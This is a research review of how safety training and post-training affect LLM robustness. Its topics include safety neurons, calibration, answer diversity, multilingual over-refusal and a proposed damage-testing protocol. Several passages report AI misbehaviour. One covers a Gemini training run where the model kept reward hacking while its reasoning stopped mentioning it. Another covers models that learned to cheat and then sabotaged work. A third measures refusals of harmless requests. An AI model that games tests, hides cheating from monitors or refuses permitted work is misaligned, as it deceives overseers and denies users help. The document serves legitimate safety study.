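In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on general conversations, then trained it with DPO on harmlessness data. Comparing each model before and after DPO isolates safety training much better than comparing a base model with a chat model.

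The researchers looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between the earlier and safety-trained versions of each model. While the earlier version was writing, they replaced those neurons' activity with the values from the safety-trained version. Replacing about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of each model's total, recovered over 90% of the safety-trained version's safety performance. Replacing randomly chosen neurons had no such effect.

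Many of these neurons also mattered for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness required different levels of activity. The neurons that mattered for reasoning were mostly different. The overlap with helpfulness fits Li and Kim's finding that safety relies on units that already served other functions. But the concentration of safety in these neurons may partly reflect the training method, which could only rescale the activity of MLP neurons and so couldn't spread the new behaviour to attention heads.

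A model may not need a few particular neurons for safety, even if they are enough to restore it. Li and Kim tested whether safety fails without them by removing the safety-critical 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which raised the success rate of harmful requests from 18% to 84%. With a system prompt, the rate rose only from 3% to 19%, so the prompt worked as a partial backup outside the network. The prompt gave little protection in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the same kind of removal raised the rate from 2% to 80% even with the prompt.

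Safety training may concentrate harmful abilities too. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning could remove harmful responses with little damage to other abilities in Llama, Qwen and OLMo models that had gone through full alignment. In Mistral-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, pruning either failed to remove the harmful responses or removed useful abilities along with them. According to the paper, only a more controlled study could show that alignment caused the difference. If it did, the loss of redundancy would be an advantage here, because the lost backups supported a harmful ability. A count of lost backups would therefore need to record which ability each one supported.

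Ordinary fine-tuning erodes safety even when the new data are harmless. Li and Kim fine-tuned two chat models on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets and measured how often they gave harmful answers on a standard test:

| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After Dolly, with units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.4% | 18.4% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.8% | 33.9% | 60.0% | 42.1% |

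Capability benchmarks did not reveal the loss of safety. Llama 2's MMLU score rose slightly after the Alpaca training, from 46.4 to 46.8. This is a measured hidden robustness loss, although the model lost safety rather than capability, and later fine-tuning caused the loss rather than safety training. During the Dolly training, more than half of the safety-critical units became complex units. The last column shows the results when Li and Kim froze both kinds of unit (for Llama 3, only those in the first 12 layers). Freezing them prevented part of the loss without lowering the models' average capability.

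Compression can have similar effects. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists quantisation, random noise and hardware faults among the simple changes that may weaken safety behaviour. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) measured the toxicity of models' answers after pruning. With an ordinary method, Llama-2-7B-chat's toxicity score rose from about 0.0075 to 0.044 at a pruning ratio of 0.2, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's reached 0.08. A method designed to preserve the parts involved in alignment kept Llama's score almost unchanged and Qwen's below 0.02. Heavier pruning lowered toxicity again, possibly because the text had become less coherent, so a low score doesn't prove that a badly damaged model is safe.

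Developers may be able to add redundancy during safety training. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B-IT, an instruction-tuned model with about 2 billion parameters, while gradually removing its safety-critical neurons, and the resulting model resisted attacks better. Removing random neurons helped much less, as did removing the safety-critical ones without the gradual schedule. Plausibly, the remaining neurons had to learn the same behaviour, as they would under dropout. If so, this kind of safety training would add redundancy for refusals. It could still take that capacity from backups for other abilities, and a robustness test limited to safety would miss that loss.

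A model might also recover during a conversation by returning to safe answers after a user has manipulated it into giving an unsafe one. The first analysis of this kind of recovery, from June 2026, is preliminary. The model's parameters don't change during the conversation, so this resembles recovery from corrupted input more than self-repair.

### Could a model run out of room for corrections?

Developers correct a model many times, so even a small use of capacity in each round could add up. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sets out a simple model of this. The alignment burden of a risk is the effort that a particular method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target for that risk. Researchers can measure the effort as the number of failures to correct, the amount of training, or the capability lost along the way, which is the alignment tax at a fixed level of safety.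 Canale assumes that the burden grows with the model's capability, N, as a power law:

burden = a × N^α

If a developer's budget grows in proportion to N, a burden takes a shrinking share of it when the exponent α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1.

Headroom is the share of capability that past corrections have not consumed:

headroom = 1 − accumulated burden / N

In Canale's example, a model of size 384 has used 180 units on corrections, leaving 53% headroom. Another round uses 180 more. If the model stays the same size, the total reaches 360 and headroom falls to 6%, too little for a further round. If the model doubles to 768, headroom stays at 53%. If α is exactly 1, each later round uses twice as many units as the one before, and doubling the model every round keeps headroom at 53%.

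The result changes when risks grow at different rates, because in the long run the fastest-growing risk that developers correct determines the outcome. Canale gives one of the corrected risks an exponent of 1.15 and the others 1 or less. With the model still doubling each round, headroom rises to 61% and then declines until too little is left for the 22nd round. Someone who estimated a single exponent from the early rounds would get about 0.91 and conclude there was no problem.

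Canale calls headroom a conceptual budget, "not a parameter count", so it shouldn't be equated with the 15% of units that Li and Kim call redundant. Real corrections don't lock parameters, and the alignment tax spreads across the network. Headroom also doesn't measure how well a model tolerates damage. A model could have plenty of room for further corrections but no backup for an important component.

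Canale estimated some of the exponents in experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The computing needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size, with an exponent of −0.05. For risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power, the exponent was 0.48. Both are below 1, though the growth rates were closer to 1 among the largest models. The estimate for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's beliefs, was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to classify.

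These experiments measured how much effort corrections take. As Canale says, they did not test whether corrections use up capability or whether such losses accumulate. One result suggests that any such losses don't simply add up. Training a model to avoid false answers also cut its risky preferences by 16 percentage points on average, and training against risky preferences cut false answers by 14 points. When one correction partly achieves another, the two together should need less capacity than the sum of what each needs alone.

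## What other robustness losses can go uncounted?

Self-repair works inside a model, but operators can also catch failures from outside. They can ask a question several times and take the most common answer, send doubtful answers to a person, retrain the model when its job changes, or read its written reasoning for signs of trouble. Post-training can weaken each of these protections while benchmark scores rise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, describes a similar problem across AI evaluation, where a score can improve while the property it represents remains uncertain.

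Some of these losses appear only under a stressor, such as a reworded question, so they are hidden robustness losses in the strict sense. Others leave the model's answers unchanged but remove a warning or a fallback. Few of the experiments separate the effects of safety training from those of the rest of post-training.

### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

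calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

An accuracy score ignores a model's confidence, which can matter a lot to an operator. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 questions right. The first is certain of 60 answers, all correct, and gives 50% confidence to the other 40, half of which are correct. A person who checks those 40 will find all 20 mistakes. The second reports 95% confidence in every answer, which doesn't help a person choose which ones to check, so checking 40 at random will find about 8 of the 20 mistakes.

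OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report made the problem widely known by comparing the model's calibration before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The paper adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for the score reward guessing.

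The pattern persists in newer models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. Nearly all base models, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were not, and these were typically overconfident.

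Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training rewards. Pretraining rewards a model for giving higher probability to the text that actually follows. A model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time could improve by lowering its confidence, so pretraining tends to close the gap. Reinforcement learning and DPO don't create the same pressure. Among three related versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

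This suggests that the training method matters more than the subject of the training data. Safety training that uses DPO or RLHF could add to the overconfidence, while a developer who taught refusals only by supervised fine-tuning might avoid most of it. The Mistral comparison doesn't test this, because it doesn't separate safety data from other data. Post-training also isn't the only cause of poor calibration, since base models became underconfident without it when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems.

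In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured the calibration of five released models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families on seven tasks. Average calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, ranged from 11.1 to 25.6 percentage points. In the two families where they tested two sizes, the larger model was better calibrated.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, partly on the model's own correct answers, cut its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while further reinforcement learning or DPO on the same data made its confidence less reliable. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the improvement may not carry over to other subjects, but it shows that a later training stage can repair this loss. In another experiment, they had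 a model look up information only when its confidence was low. It got 95% of the possible accuracy gain on a trivia benchmark with 58% of the lookups.

Other remedies act at different stages. *CALIBER* (2026) adds rewards for accurate confidence to reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models are overconfident when they assess their own answers, and uses this finding to propose a method that needs no retraining. The Princeton study of AI agents found that newer commercial models' confidence matched their success rates better, so calibration is not getting steadily worse.

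### Answers that fail together

Asking one model a question several times and taking a majority vote, like N-version programming, helps only if the answers don't all go wrong together. Post-training makes the answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through each stage of training in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They collected 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learned mainly from reasoning examples that two other models had written, and the Instruct version from a wider range of sources. A third group went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The changes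 below are in percentage points of the base model's variety:

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

Vocabulary and phrasing stayed at least as varied as before, so someone who read a few answers might not notice that they all meant the same thing.

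On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56% to about 80%. It raised the post-trained Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, but that model was still much more accurate, getting 93% right on a single attempt. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception. This is close to a common-cause failure, which asking more times cannot fix.

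A score from a single attempt can rank two models in the wrong order for an operator who can run several attempts. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, Think solved 87.7% of problems in one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts worked, Instruct led by 98.2% to 95.7%.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 83% on IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one coding benchmark and under 10% on HumanEval. Creative writing and questions where people's values differ have no answer key to separate useful variety from error, and a narrower range of answers may leave out reasonable views.

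This experiment gives little reason to blame safety training in particular. The largest fall in variety followed supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, and the researchers didn't isolate the safety data. The Instruct version, which started from the Think version's fine-tuned model, regained a median of 40% of the lost variety with data from wider sources, but DPO and reinforcement learning then removed that gain. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that better data can slow the loss, but that raising the final level probably requires a different training objective. Models that skipped the earlier stages and had only reinforcement learning preserved variety, but solved just 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems in one attempt. Turning off the Think model's written reasoning lowered its accuracy without restoring variety.

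### Easy questions and small changes of wording

People tend to expect a system that can answer hard questions to answer easy ones too. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger, more heavily tuned models still made mistakes on questions that people find easy. The newer models also often gave a plausible wrong answer where earlier ones had avoided the question. An average score doesn't show where the errors fall, so an operator couldn't use it to identify easy tasks that need no checking. They also found that scaling and tuning made models more stable when people rephrased a question, although some sensitivity remained.

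*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reached a less favourable result on wording. It compared Llama 2 with its chat version by asking each model the same questions in several paraphrases, and used a ratio to measure sensitivity:

sensitivity = variation between paraphrases / total variation

The ratio was consistently higher for the chat model. The paper suggests that post-training may have overfitted the model, tying its answers too closely to particular wordings.

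The loss of variety is another possible explanation. Suppose the base model's answers have 1 unit of variation between paraphrases and 4 units among repeated answers to the same paraphrase. The ratio of paraphrase variation to total variation is then 20%. If post-training cuts the variation among repeated answers to 1 unit and changes nothing else, the ratio rises to 50%, although rewording has no more effect than before. For an operator who asks each question only once, the change in accuracy between paraphrases would be a more useful measure. The Princeton researchers used that measure and found that rewording lowers some agents' accuracy, but they tested only finished models.

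### Can the model still learn a new job?

A developer may need to adapt a finished model to a new language, product or task. Researchers could test whether safety training makes this harder by training a helpful-only model and its safety-trained copy on the same new data, then comparing how much each learned and forgot. Benchmark scores taken before the new training would not show any difference in how well the models adapt.

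The available evidence is less direct. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the original worked solutions to GSM8K, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Accuracy rose to 94.6% when they instead used correct solutions that the model had written. Training a finished model on correct examples of a task can therefore make it worse at that task, probably because the examples disrupt its own way of reasoning. Using the model's own solutions avoided the problem here, but the model must already be able to solve many of the tasks.

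This doesn't show that post-training reduced the model's ability to adapt, because Xie and colleagues didn't run the same test on the base model. Olmo 3 also partly recovered its variety, which shows that a heavily trained model can still change a great deal. The better-documented risk is that adaptation removes safety behaviour, as Li and Kim found when they fine-tuned chat models on harmless data.

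### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. It is the loss most closely tied to safety training, because ordinary instruction training does little to teach a model to refuse. Models can also answer such requests in less detail than they otherwise would.

Ordinary benign tasks don't reveal over-refusal because they rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour. A model that refuses too readily can still get full marks on school mathematics problems, since they don't resemble dangerous requests. Tests of harmful requests don't reveal it either, because refusing is the right response there. To find over-refusal, researchers need harmless requests that look dangerous.

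Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used three sets of such requests to test whether the cost is the same in every language. They translated English requests into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, for a total of 1,800 prompts. They compared four released models with 27 to 72 billion parameters against copies whose parameters they had edited to remove an internal pattern associated with refusal. Another AI model then judged which answer was more helpful:

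safety cost = share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the copy without the safety behaviour

For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the alignment tax was higher in the other languages than in English. Llama 3.3 showed smaller differences. In many cases, speakers of other languages got both a higher tax and weaker protection against harmful answers. Qwen3 was an exception, with a lower tax in several other languages than in English, apparently because its safety behaviour often failed to engage in those languages.

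Counting only refusals would have missed much of the inequality between languages. Differences in refusal rates largely explained the differences in alignment tax on the set of requests closest to real danger. On the other two sets, refusal rates varied little between languages, but the tax still varied. When both the model and its edited copy answered, the judge usually preferred one because it gave more usable detail or covered more of the subject. A general multilingual benchmark did not show the inequality either. In other languages, the score gap between each model and its edited copy differed from the gap in English by an average of only 0.6 points for Llama 3.3 and 1.9 points for Qwen2.5.

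Editing out the refusal pattern may alter other abilities, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two models from the same base, Qwen3-8B-Base. Both learned from 60,000 instructions in six languages. One then received 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. The table gives the safety cost for this pair and for the released Qwen3-32B:

| Language | Retrained 8B pair | Released 32B model and edited copy |
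|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

English speakers were worst affected in both cases, the reverse of the study's main finding. In the retrained pair, all the safety data were in English, so the learned caution probably took effect less often in other languages. Which language's speakers are worst affected therefore depends on the model and its training data.

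These percentages don't measure the share of answers that safety training made worse. The judge could declare a tie, so a figure of 42% doesn't show whether the safety-trained model won less often, equally often or more often than the other. The retrained pair also differed in more than safety data, because the version without it was trained on an extra 20,000 multilingual instructions. Those could have improved its answers outside English, but they don't easily explain why the figure was highest in English. Even so, this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training than any test of the other losses discussed here.

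Developers may be able to reduce over-refusal by changing the supervised fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models over-refused and gave unsafe answers about as often as the released versions, which had also gone through the later training stages. The team warned that this may not hold for other model families. If it does, developers would need to look for over-refusal and overconfidence at different stages, since DPO and reinforcement learning appear to cause most of the overconfidence.

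### Reasoning that no longer reveals cheating

A person or a monitoring program can check a reasoning model's written working for signs of misbehaviour. They often look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a test grades its work instead of doing the task. This monitoring is a backup for the tests, and it fails if the model keeps cheating but stops mentioning it.

Google documented such a case in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. This was an error, not standard safety training, and Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*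 (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure is based on words rather than cases of cheating. Suppose the 26% rise means the model cheated 126 times at the end of training for every 100 times at the start. Silent cheating would then have risen from about 11 cases to 46, while openly mentioned cheating would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that searched for the usual words would have recorded a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

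In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which supports the explanation that the penalty caused the change. Both results come from a small-scale analysis, and the run with the penalty was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ in released models.

Other training choices can have similar effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used open models to repeat an earlier Anthropic experiment. When the researchers added a penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting version, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. This penalty is a general tool for keeping training stable, not specifically a safety measure.

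Safety training can also put direct pressure on a model's reasoning. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a speaker describes training a model not to pursue hidden goals. The reinforcement learning stage rewards only the model's actions, because rewarding its reasoning could teach it to fool a grader. But the supervised stage before it still shapes the reasoning to some extent, so the risk is reduced but not removed.

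Developers also can't report this loss without a test for it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

### When training makes a model more robust

Post-training can also add protection. In Olmo 3, post-training as a whole raised the chance of solving a GSM8K problem on a single attempt from 56% to 93%. Most users would value this gain in reliability far more than variety among 16 attempts.

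Safety training has helped in at least two experiments. The training method in *Addition by Subtraction* made refusals more resistant to attack. In the Anthropic experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. RLHF safety training on varied situations was one of three measures that worked against this spread. In the attempt to repeat the experiment with open models, cheating appeared consistently but wider misbehaviour appeared less consistently, so the benefit may vary between models.

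### How strong is the evidence for each loss?

The evidence that safety training is responsible is strongest for over-refusal. For most of the other losses, it points to post-training in general or to a particular training method:

| Loss | Test that reveals it | Measured size | Evidence that safety training causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Compare confidence with accuracy | Average gap of 11 to 26 points in five open models | Indirect: preference training and reinforcement learning do damage, but no test isolates safety data |
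| Variety of answers | Compare the meanings of repeated answers | 62% to 66% lost in Olmo 3 | Weak: strong evidence for post-training as a whole |
| Stability under rewording | Ask the same question in several ways | Higher sensitivity ratio in Llama 2 Chat, but mixed results elsewhere | Weak: the ratio may reflect lost variety |
| Adaptability | Train matched models on the same new task | Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% in one case | None: no matched model without safety training |
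| Helpfulness on harmless requests | Use requests that only look dangerous | Judge preferred the version without safety training in 40% to 58% of comparisons in the retrained pair | Fairly strong: a near-matched retraining test |
| Readable reasoning | Compare cheating with what the reasoning mentions | Silent share rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | None for standard safety training: the cause was an accidental penalty in a small run |

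## How could the hidden loss be measured and priced?

Researchers could measure the hidden loss by damaging a helpful-only model and a safety-trained copy of it in the same ways, then comparing how fast their performance falls. They could price the difference as engineers price a spare part, by multiplying the extra chance of failure by what a failure costs. Nobody appears to have run the whole experiment. The protocol below is a proposal that combines methods researchers have already used separately:

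1. Define what counts as a failure and the conditions in which the model will work.
2. Take a base model, a helpful-only model and a safety-trained model from the same pretraining run.
3. Check that the helpful-only and safety-trained models have equal benchmark scores before any damage.
4. Apply several stressors to every model, in steps from mild to severe.
5. Plot performance against damage and find where each model falls below a fixed threshold.
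6. Convert the difference into an expected cost, and compare it with the cost of a repair and with the harm that safety training prevents.

### What counts as a failure?

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, explain how engineers could apply established reliability methods to AI. They argue that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. "This coding assistant is reliable" has none of these. A testable version would be that the assistant, when compressed to 4 bits per parameter and given requests in English, repairs at least 70% of a fixed set of bugs without deleting other files.

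Their definition of failure covers how a system reaches its result. An agent that completes a task with a password it had no permission to use has failed, while one that lacks the information it needs and asks a person has succeeded. This could change how models compare, because a damaged safety-trained model might answer fewer questions but pass more of the doubtful ones to a person, which a plain accuracy score would count as lost robustness.

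The evidence also becomes outdated when the system changes. Pan and colleagues say that developers should record any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and retest whatever the change affects. A developer would therefore have to measure the margin again for each new version.

### Three models from one pretraining run

The helpful-only model helps separate the effect of safety training from that of instruction training. Developers should give it extra ordinary training in place of the safety data, as Yoon and colleagues did with their retrained pair. Otherwise, any difference could come from the amount of training instead of its content. The base model is still useful because it shows how much the rest of post-training changed the model.

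Researchers have already trained sets of models much like this. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes helpful-only, safety-only and two-stage versions trained from the same source models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two OpenAI models that differed only in the method of safety training. They had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other training data. Neither was a helpful-only model, but the experiment shows that a leading company can make this kind of controlled comparison.

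All three models should also start from the same point in pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The later version had better benchmark scores before instruction tuning, but after the same tuning it did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks.

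Springer and colleagues also trained much smaller models from scratch and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, even though the longer pretraining had improved their ordinary scores. The effect didn't appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may depend on size. But a researcher who compared models from different points in pretraining could mistake this added fragility for an effect of safety training.

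Chance differences between training runs could also mislead. Training three copies each of the helpful-only and safety-trained models, with different random seeds, would show how large those differences are. With the base model, that makes seven. Testing each model undamaged and under five stressors at four levels each would take 147 evaluations.

### Which kinds of damage to apply

Engineers often test parts under harsher conditions than normal so that failures appear sooner. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do this with AI: giving the system more tasks, corrupting its input, or worsening its surroundings, for example by making its tools fail. The protocol also includes damage to the model itself.

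| Stressor | How to increase the damage | What to keep the same for every model |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Prune more parameters or store them with fewer bits | Compression method and any text used to tune it |
| Component removal | Remove larger sets of components | Components removed, with a control set of equal size |
| Benign fine-tuning | Use more data or a higher learning rate (larger changes at each step) | Data and their order |
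| Corrupted input | Corrupt a larger share of each question | Questions and the words corrupted |
| Tool faults | Raise the chance of a fault at each step | Agent software, tasks and faults |

Compression results depend heavily on the method. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* reports that models collapse when researchers prune about 50% of whole structures such as neurons or layers. With good methods for pruning individual parameters, performance stays stable up to about 60%. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, used a simpler method that removes the smallest parameters, and losses in their Pythia models rose steeply after about 20%. A pruning margin of 30% therefore means little unless the developer names the pruning method.

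Average accuracy can hide some of the damage from compression. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an earlier finding that quantisation changed 5% to 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, even when accuracy fell by less than 2%. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that after compression to 3 bits, models gave stereotyped answers on 6% to 21% of the test items where they had previously shown no bias. Researchers should therefore record which answers change as well as how many are right.

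Component removal needs a control, because deleting enough of any model will damage it. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, selected the 0.5% of parameters that mattered most for code but not for general text. Removing them cut three models' scores on the coding benchmark HumanEval to zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 62.8 to zero, but only to 59.8 when the researchers instead removed an equal number of other parameters of similar size.

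Kum and colleagues also removed the same parameters from compressed versions of the models and from versions fine-tuned by a different method. Coding performance fell to zero or close to it in nearly all of the 21 model pairs. This suggests that researchers could choose components in the helpful-only model and remove the same ones from its safety-trained copy. But the study didn't test safety training, so researchers would need to check that those components still supported the same ability in the copy.

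Testing random damage would also be useful, since real faults don't target the most important components. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) simulates a memory error by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen parameter and leaving them flipped while an agent works. The experiment took 6,814 runs, including runs with no flipped bits. Random testing needs many runs because any single error may be harmless.

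For tool faults, the kind of fault can matter more than the number. In the Princeton tests of AI agents, most models lost little accuracy when tools failed, but retries fixed most of those failures. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used a mix of faults based on problems reported by software developers, 91% of which persist until someone fixes them. Average task-completion scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Of the two models tested, the one with 120 billion parameters kept no more of its original score than the one with 20 billion.

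*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes loud faults, such as an error message, from quiet ones that an agent has to infer, such as a wrong value in the usual format. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) ran five agents through 120 scenarios with various faults. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. The agents usually failed by confidently using incorrect data, not by crashing, so a test with only loud faults would overestimate the margin.

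Researchers also need to check that the planned faults occurred. Iannillo and colleagues found no fault in 12% of the runs in which they had planned to inject one, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs increases the average fall in score from 60% to 67%.

### Reading the margin from a damage curve

A damage curve shows a model's performance at each level of damage. The self-repair margin is the point where the curve crosses the chosen threshold. Suppose researchers prune three models and require a score of at least 60. These numbers are invented:

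| Parameters pruned | Base | Helpful-only | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62 | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 61 | 79 | 78 |
| 20% | 60 | 76 | 70 |
| 30% | 55 | 68 | 52 |
| 40% | 42 | 50 | 30 |

Drawing straight lines between the measured points gives a margin of 20% for the base model, 34% for the helpful-only model and 26% for the safety-trained model. Post-training as a whole made the model more robust, but the safety training reduced the margin by 8 or 9 percentage points. Comparing only the base and safety-trained models would miss that loss.

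The undamaged scores won't always match so neatly. If the safety-trained model starts 2 points lower, those 2 points belong to the ordinary alignment tax, and researchers shouldn't count them again as a hidden loss. They can subtract them:

hidden loss at a given level of damage = gap between the two models under damage − gap before damage

At 30% pruning, the hidden loss in the example is (68 − 52) − (80 − 80) = 16 points. If each score came from 300 separate questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about 8 points, which is well below the 16-point loss but large enough to obscure a loss of 5. Giving both models the same questions would usually make the comparison more precise.

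Models with equal scores can recover differently from damage, so comparing scores alone can miss a loss of robustness. Gupta and colleagues tested six Pythia models, all of which picked the right name in 99% to 100% of sentences when intact. After similar damage, the three smallest recovered fully, while the three largest recovered less than half of what they had lost. These models differ in size rather than safety training, but the same comparison would work for a helpful-only model and its safety-trained copy.

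"The same damage" can mean removing the same contribution from each model or doing the same thing to each model. Gupta and colleagues matched the contribution they removed, because ten heads might contribute more in one model than in another. This is the right choice for measuring self-repair. To estimate a cost, researchers should match what an operator does, such as compressing both models to 4 bits. If safety training makes a model lose more from that compression, the operator bears the loss whether the cause is weaker repair or greater initial damage.

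Fitting a formula to the curve can save measurements. For mathematics and code in Pythia models, Cheng and colleagues found that pruning losses roughly follow one shape:

added loss = A × (share pruned / 0.3)^γ

The loss here is the increase in how badly the model predicts a correct answer. A is the loss at 30% pruning, and γ determines how sharply the curve bends. Because models shared the same γ, the team could fit the formula with half the usual measurements and almost the same accuracy. Question answering followed no common curve, so researchers would have to measure it fully. Rearranging the formula gives the margin for any acceptable loss, L:

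margin = 0.3 × (L / A)^(1/γ)

If γ is 2 and L is 0.1, safety training that raised A from 0.4 to 0.9 would reduce the margin from 15% to 10%.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes a similar measure for AI agents. It varies how many times in a row an agent must succeed, how much the wording of a task changes and how often tools fail. The critical threshold is the point where reliability falls below an acceptable level. In tests of two models, reworded and cluttered instructions reduced one model's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. If an operator required 90%, that model would have reached the threshold before the heaviest rewording in the test.

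### A margin that researchers have measured and restored

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* contains the closest existing example of this procedure. The researchers trained a small transformer (4 million parameters, no MLPs) to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only correct sequences. They then corrupted between 10% and 90% of the numbers in each test sequence and recorded how often the model still gave the right next number. Its accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were corrupted, so its margin at the 50% accuracy threshold was about 40%.

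Next, they fine-tuned copies of the model on corrupted sequences. Training with half the numbers corrupted raised the margin from 40% to 90% and left accuracy on clean sequences at 99.7%, compared with 99.9%. The true margin may be higher, because 90% was the heaviest corruption tested. A benchmark of clean sequences would have shown almost no difference between the two models, although one tolerated more than twice as much corruption.

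Heavier training was worse for both the margin and clean accuracy. With 70% corruption during fine-tuning, the margin rose by less and clean accuracy fell to 92.2%. At 90%, clean accuracy fell to 60.0%. A developer who tries to restore a margin could therefore increase the ordinary alignment tax, and should measure both after each attempt.

The result was less clear-cut in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a full language model, where fine-tuning on corrupted text generally helped but no single amount of corruption worked best. The gains were clearest on factual questions and smaller on science and common-sense questions. Adding irrelevant sentences did little harm even before fine-tuning, so training had little to improve.

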